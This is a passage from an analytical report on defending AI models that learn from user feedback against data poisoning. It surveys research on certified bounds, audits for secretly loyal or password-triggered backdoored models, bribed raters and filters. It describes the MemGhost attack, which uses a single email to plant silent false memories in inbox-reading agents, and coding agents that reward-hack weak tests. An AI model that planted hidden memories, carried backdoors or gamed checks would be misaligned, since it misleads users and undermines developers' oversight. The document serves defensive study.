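Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculated limits of this kind, called certificates, for harder problems. Their attacker sees the whole course of training and chooses each poisoned example in response. They derived certificates for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, and tested them on image classification with 1–5% of the data poisoned. The attacks they tried always did less damage than the certified limit. They also applied the method to a simple reward model that scored answers for helpfulness and correctness, and used the certificates to choose training settings that made the model harder to corrupt.

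That reward model was linear and used features from BERT, an older language model that the researchers kept fixed. They leave deep networks trained on human feedback, including chatbots, to future work. Their experiments also measured average performance on ordinary data, which can hide what happens to one subject. In the running-average example, an attacker who supplies 5% of all ratings might supply 90% of those about invoicing. The estimate for that subject could then reach $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.92$.

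### What theory implies about a long series of updates

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) asked when a model that learns from successive batches can still reach the right answer despite poisoned data. They studied methods that train on the latest batch but penalise large changes to the existing weights.

Their results depend on how many batches the attacker poisons, how large a change he can make to each, and whether he shifts the data in a consistent direction or only adds noise. If he poisons a constant fraction of batches and shifts them, no method of this type can guarantee that the model will converge on the right answer, even if each shift is limited. A consistent shift looks just like a real change in the world, so any penalty strong enough to block it would also block legitimate learning. Unlimited noise in a constant fraction of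 batches also rules out this guarantee.

Hu and Duan found a defence for cases in which the number of poisoned batches stays fixed while training continues. It compares the last two changes to the weights, because a single large change could come from a poisoned batch or from a clean batch correcting earlier damage. The defence removes the influence of older batches and calculates a score for the latest two. If the score is far above its recent average, it discards both batches.

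For a linear model, with $K$ poisoned batches among $T$, they proved that the remaining error is at most roughly proportional to

$$\frac{K^2}{T}.$$

With 10 poisoned batches, this ratio is 1 if there are 100 batches in total and 0.01 if there are 10,000. But if the attacker poisons a tenth of all batches, $K$ is $0.1T$ and the ratio is $0.01T$, which grows as training continues. So an attacker who adds a few false ratings to every update is in a stronger position than one who attacks heavily a few times.

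In experiments on two image models, Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 batches and detected all 10. On one model, accuracy stayed "deceptively stable" during the attack, so changes in the weights were a much better warning than the test results.

This might not work on a chatbot. The full method stores about $3p^2$ numbers for a model with $p$ weights. For 8 billion weights, at two bytes per number, that is nearly 400 million terabytes. Hu and Duan suggest approximations that need only a small multiple of $p$, which would be manageable. A bigger difficulty is that their attacks were designed to make the model worse overall, whereas two hundred false ratings about invoicing, spread through a month of honest feedback, might change the weights too little to stand out.

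### Audits and a model that keeps changing

An audit is a deliberate search for hidden faults in a trained model, done by questioning the model or examining its internal activity. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which Forethought calls a rough research note, considers how to make audits work against an attacker who wants a future AI system to be secretly loyal to them. The attacker might be a company insider or a foreign government, with far more access than a user who rates answers.

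Under Forethought's preferred plan, a company audits every finished model, stops anyone from swapping it for another, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. Forethought suspected in January 2026 that leading companies did only the audits. Forethought proposes that one team try to plant hidden behaviour while another tries to find it, with each side improving in turn. Behaviour triggered by a password is especially hard to find, because auditors are unlikely to guess the password. Forethought also suggests that companies may need to restrict who knows the details of their audits and data filters, because an attacker who can practise against them has a large advantage, which is also why filter engineers hide their scores.

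The record of training data could also help against ordinary poisoned feedback by showing auditors where to look. A developer could list the subjects on which a few accounts supplied most of the ratings. If 20 accounts gave 200 favourable ratings to one invoicing program, the auditors would know to test the model on invoicing, even though the fixed test set didn't cover it. This would fail if the attacker used examples that seemed unrelated to his goal, as in the experiments that hid a preference in ordinary-looking comparisons.

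An audit of one version also becomes less reliable as the model learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend putting copies of a model through long simulated histories with ordinary and hostile users. Testers would pause the learning at intervals and measure how each copy had changed. They could then use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how the public version will change. A "circuit-breaker" would pause or reverse learning when the forecasts became unreliable.

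The main difficulty is that small differences in what a model learns may grow over time, as they do in the weather. Even if a hundred simulated histories are harmless, another could be harmful, and an attacker will look for the inputs that the simulations missed. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and argue that developers should start collecting evidence on today's systems, partly to learn which ways of updating a model make it more predictable.

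### How well each filter safeguard transfers

| Safeguard | Does it transfer? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery plan with an earlier version ready | Yes | OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in about a day once it knew of the fault |
| No penalties based on feedback alone | Yes | A developer can ignore a suspicious rating without punishing anyone |
| Fixed tests for known faults | Yes | A few well-chosen questions can reveal a strong effect |
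| Cap on each account's contribution | In part | It raises the attacker's costs, but a larger user base may not raise them further |
| Account reputation | In part | Many ratings have no correct value to check them against |
| Delay and secrecy | In part | The answers are public, and fast updates need fresh feedback |
| Comparison of old and new versions | In part | Averages hide narrow changes, and checking every subject is expensive |
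| Several detectors or reward signals | In part | A high score on one reward signal can cancel a low score on another |
| Discarding examples that lower test scores | Only against broad damage | The tests may not include the subject under attack |
| Fixed tests for unknown faults | No | Nobody has written the question that would reveal them |
| Adjusting thresholds | No | A chatbot has no single score to divide good answers from bad |

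## Learning only from curated or trusted feedback

A developer that can't reliably detect poisoned examples in public feedback can refuse to train on that feedback until someone has vetted it. Versions of this policy range from the strictest, where the model learns nothing from users, to the loosest, where each customer can retrain a private copy.

| What may change the weights | What an attacker must do | What the developer gives up |
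|---|---|---|
| Nothing from users | Poison other training data or the model's stored notes | Everything users could teach the weights |
| Ratings from paid or vetted people | Bribe a rater or become one | Rare subjects, speed and ordinary users' opinions |
| Examples that trusted people write about problems found in public use | Mislead the writers | Speed, and the cost of the writers' time |
| Outcomes that a program can check | Find harmful behaviour that passes the check | Subjects without a clear right answer |
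| Public feedback, after a delay and filtering | Write feedback that passes the filter | Fresh feedback and some honest dissent |
| A customer's own data, in a separate copy | Get poison into that customer's data | Lessons shared between customers, and cheap computing |

### Frozen weights and paid raters

Freezing the weights stops a false rating from changing the model, but it does not protect against recommendations planted in web pages or stored notes. If the developer trains the next release on user data, the protection lasts only until that release.

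If only paid raters can influence training, an attacker has to bribe one or get hired. The developer knows who its raters are and can test them on questions with known answers. It can also assign their work at random, which may be the best protection. If one conversation in a million concerns invoicing programs, a rater who judges 100 randomly chosen conversations a day for 250 days has about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one of them, so bribing him to favour one program would be nearly useless. The dishonest rater whom Rando and Tramèr imagined was far more dangerous because he wrote his own prompts.

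By the same arithmetic, a thousand paid raters would judge only about 25 conversations on invoicing in a year, while the public would have 120,000.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid, trained annotators supplied the main reward, and seven of the eight versions that Meta tested on the public increased users' engagement. But the annotators' judgements went out of date quickly, so a developer that depends on raters has to keep paying them for new ones. A reward model trained on labels up to late September 2024 agreed with annotators on 60.8% of comparisons from live chats in that batch, but on only 50.3% in October's, which is about chance.

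Meta also tested whether it helps to have three annotators judge each pair of answers. The extra judgments made the test much more reliable but did not improve training. On a test made up of unanimous verdicts, a reward model trained only on unanimous verdicts scored 70.9%. One trained on a single verdict per pair, picked at random from the three, scored 71.0%, and an untrained one scored 66.8%.

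Extra raters might still guard against bribery, though not very well on matters of taste. Suppose three raters compare two equally good answers. Two are honest and choose at random, and the third always favours a sponsor. If the developer keeps one randomly chosen verdict per pair, about 67 in 100 will favour the sponsor and 33 won't. If it keeps only unanimous pairs, about 25 in 100 will remain, all favouring the sponsor. The sponsor's lead shrinks only from about 33 verdicts to 25. When the sponsored answer is clearly worse, though, the honest raters vote against it and the developer discards the pair.

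Honest raters can also share a mistake, especially if they follow the same instructions. Meta's twelfth version used far more emoji than earlier ones. The reward model scored that version's answers higher in over 70% of comparisons on user conversations, but users engaged with it less. Nie and colleagues blame overfitting, in which training exploits quirks of the reward model. But their remedy included new guidelines for annotators, so the annotators' judgements had probably contributed to the problem.

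Raters may also hand the job to a chatbot. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, let annotators consult chatbots and search engines but prohibited them from relying entirely on a language model. Their results support that rule. When people selected comparisons from public datasets to train a reward model, its average test score rose by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 when language models alone selected them. In another experiment, the score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 when they had detailed guidelines and research tools.

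A rater who pastes in a chatbot's verdicts is therefore paid for human judgment but supplies labels that may add almost nothing. Pasting in the chatbot's answers as well could pass on its hidden preferences.

### Public problems, trusted answers

Developers can use public conversations to find out where a model fails and have trusted people write the correct answers. Google does this with its Gemini chatbot. According to the August 2026 questions and answers that accompany Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models.

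Meta's experience shows why public conversations are worth reading. Its model often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and its reward model had learned to score the English replies higher. English-speaking raters inventing their own prompts might never have noticed the problem. After Meta collected examples from public use and had annotators compare more answers to Hindi prompts, the failure rate on a set of difficult cases fell from 75% to 1.5%.

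Under this design, an attacker can influence which subjects the writers look at, but not directly what they write. For example, he could send hundreds of complaints that the assistant never mentions his invoicing program. Meta's method of choosing conversations would weaken even this attack, because it removes prompts that closely resemble one another and caps each character at 3% of the sample. If the complaints did reach a writer, she would look into invoicing programs and decide for herself. The attacker's best remaining option would be to plant a web page that she might use in her research.

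The cost is manageable for occasional updates. At ten minutes each, 10,000 examples would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. Specialists charge more, and a company would need many of them to cover medicine, law and tax in dozens of countries. The work is also too slow for a five-hour cycle, and it requires strangers to read private conversations. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, but the text may still identify someone.

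### Outcomes that a program can check

Checking outcomes automatically is much faster. If a coding agent is rewarded when its code passes a set of tests, users' opinions don't affect the reward. An attacker then needs harmful code that still passes the tests. For example, a login routine that skips a security check may pass every test of whether people can log in.

An attacker may also be able to write the tests. Customers decide what counts as passing in their own projects, so he could set up projects in which the insecure version passes and the secure one fails. The developer could insist on its own tests, but then it would learn mostly about problems it had already thought of.

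Even without an attacker, a model can learn to exploit weak checks during training. Besides the reward hacks at Cursor, Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to split code into artificially small functions because this improves its score on a complexity measure. They expect clearer signals as agents take on longer jobs, since users will judge finished work instead of single edits. But there will be fewer judgements, so each dishonest one may carry more weight.

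This approach suits programming and mathematics best, because programs can often check the answers. No program can reliably judge whether a reply to a grieving person was tactful or whether a contract is sound.

### What ordinary feedback is worth

Developers would lose little by ignoring ordinary feedback if models learned little from it. Most conversations contain hardly any feedback. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The user's next message expressed no opinion of the answer in 82% of them, a negative opinion in 17% and a positive one in 1%.

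Praise can also be misleading. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two datasets, WildChat and LMSYS, the second of which came from the site that became Arena. In both, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS they were also of lower quality, and many came from users trying to get a model to break its rules. When the model gave in, these users praised it to encourage it to continue.

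Liu, Zhang and Choi then trained two small models to favour answers that users had praised and avoid ones they had criticised. On a test of difficult questions, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 after training on WildChat feedback. The other model's score barely changed with LMSYS but rose from −19.0 to 11.7 with WildChat. That model reached 49.0 and 56.2 when trained instead to imitate a stronger model's answers to random prompts from the same collections.

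Users may be only partly responsible for these results. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to identify praise and criticism in messages, and in a check on full conversations, its labels (praise, criticism or neither) were correct only 55% of the time.

Meta tried direct feedback on its general assistant, Meta AI. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users attach to about one message in 1,000. They trained a model to predict these reactions and added its prediction $L$ to the existing scores for helpfulness $H$ and safety $S$:

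$$R = 0.7H + 0.3S + wL.$$

This is a simplification, because each score applied to its own set of prompts. In a public test, Love reactions rose by 9.7% with $w=0.1$ and by 28% with $w=0.3$. But helpfulness and safety scores fell, and strong optimisation produced answers ending with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Han and colleagues still defend the approach, because expert annotators follow researchers' guidelines and may not want what ordinary users want. Their predictor's scores also had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the assistant. That suggests developers could use public feedback more cautiously, to predict whether users will dislike a new version without rewarding the model for pleasing them. Nie and colleagues took an approach in between. They found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and used only two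 of them, thumbs-up reactions and whether the user kept chatting, to help select training examples.

### Filtering public feedback before use

Peng and colleagues make the best case for keeping public feedback and cleaning it up. They had a language model sort WildChat users' reactions into levels of satisfaction, discarded the unclear ones, and trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000. On a test designed to prevent models from relying on superficial cues such as length and style, their model scored 69.7%, while the best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On an older, widely used test, their model did worse than seven of the eight.

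Skywork-Reward-V2 allows a closer comparison because one of its reward models started from the same 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model as Peng and colleagues' version. It was trained on carefully curated comparisons, and it beat their version, which was trained on filtered public feedback, on every test the two studies shared. But it used about 140 times as much data, and its lead on the test of superficial cues was only 70.1% to 69.7%. Filtered public feedback did surprisingly well for its quantity.

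Part of the value of user feedback comes from the number of people who give it. When Peng and colleagues drew the same amount of feedback from ten times as many users, the reward model improved. A small team of vetted raters can't supply that variety. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) also reports better results from direct signals, though for a system that recommends videos. Training on users' behaviour increased watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training on a reward model's scores.

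Some users had complained when a model rightly refused a harmful request. In the filtering step, a language model found 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and Peng and colleagues corrected the labels. The correction raised the share of test cases in which their smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%, but it also lowered the model's preference for helpful answers to harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%.

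So a few hundred labels on a sensitive subject can greatly change what a reward model prefers, which is consistent with the experiments on deliberate poisoning. A faulty filter could therefore do as much damage as an attacker. Filters also vary in how well they work. Han and colleagues tried to remove similar complaints with a simple safety classifier and saw only marginal improvement.

A language model can often tell that a refusal was justified, but it can't tell whether someone who praises an invoicing program is a satisfied customer or its owner. An attacker who writes plausible praise from accounts old enough to have passed any waiting period would probably get past the screening.

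### Separate copies, and an attack by email

If each customer's feedback changes only that customer's copy of the model, a dishonest user can corrupt only his own copy. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose code often follows its own conventions. Fallah and colleagues likewise trained the add-on weights in their experiment on a single deployment.

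Each copy costs more to run and has less data to learn from. Fallah and colleagues ran one 8-billion-weight model on two high-end processors, using one to answer and the other to train. To make the most of limited data, their system kept each session available for up to 50 updates with the best algorithm. This would also give a poisoned session more influence, though they did not test that. A hospital with its own copy would also miss corrections that other hospitals had already made.

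Separation assumes that a customer's data comes from the customer, but an assistant that reads email takes in text from anyone. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) exploited this with MemGhost, an attack on personal agents that check a user's inbox and keep notes between sessions. The attacker has no access to the agent and can send only one email. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves a false fact or preference, gives the user no hint that it has done so, and acts on it in a later session.

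Crude instructions to save something silently never worked on the two strongest combinations of agent and model. The researchers therefore built a practice agent and used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write emails that fooled it. They then tried 56 new cases:

| Agent and model | Agent checks the inbox by itself | User asks it to check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 49 of 56 succeeded | 42 of 56 |
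| Claude Code toolkit with Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 56 succeeded | 27 of 56 |

The emails also worked on agents with a different kind of memory. One automated detector missed about 92% of the emails. Another missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw, but only 40% of those on the Claude-based agent. Developers who want an AI judge to vet feedback could face the same problem, because an attacker could likewise practise against a similar judge.

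MemGhost works only if the user doesn't read the agent's notes, and most people don't. The damage is limited to that user unless the developer later trains shared weights on the affected conversations. To mislead a million people directly, the attacker would have to send a million emails and, like any spammer, get them past spam filters.

An agent could save fewer memories and retrieve them less often, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the settings that make an agent save and retrieve memories readily also make it better at long tasks.

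### What developers say they do

Most large developers keep the right to train on at least some users' conversations. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied six American companies in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' conversations by default. They also found that the companies' policies often left out essential information.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations and their use of its coding agent, Codex, unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company trains on consumers' chats and coding sessions if they allow it. It also uses conversations flagged for safety review, including to train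 the models that enforce its rules. If a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic may store the entire conversation for up to five years and train on it.

Google trains its models on saved Gemini activity when the Keep Activity setting is on. If the setting is off and a user submits feedback, Google may use that feedback and the previous 24 hours of chats. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows training on code, prompts and editing actions only when the customer has turned off Privacy Mode.

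Businesses get more protection by default, since OpenAI doesn't train on their data and Cursor turns on Privacy Mode for Enterprise teams. Cursor's five-hour loop therefore probably learns mostly from individuals and smaller companies, whose code may look quite different from a bank's.

Privacy rules can also hinder defences against poisoning. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. This protects people who rate a sensitive conversation, but per-account caps and reputation scores depend on knowing which ratings came from the same account. Anthropic could apply these checks before removing the ID, or replace the ID with a code, though its policy doesn't mention either option.

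The policies include much less about how the companies use ratings after collecting them. A rating could serve as a reward, pick out conversations for experts to read, or only measure how well a release is doing. OpenAI and Anthropic don't specify which, and they don't describe any caps or delays. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists users, human trainers and researchers among its sources of training data, but not how much each one counts. OpenAI's policies also don't state whether it still uses ratings as a reward, as it did for the sycophantic GPT-4o update.
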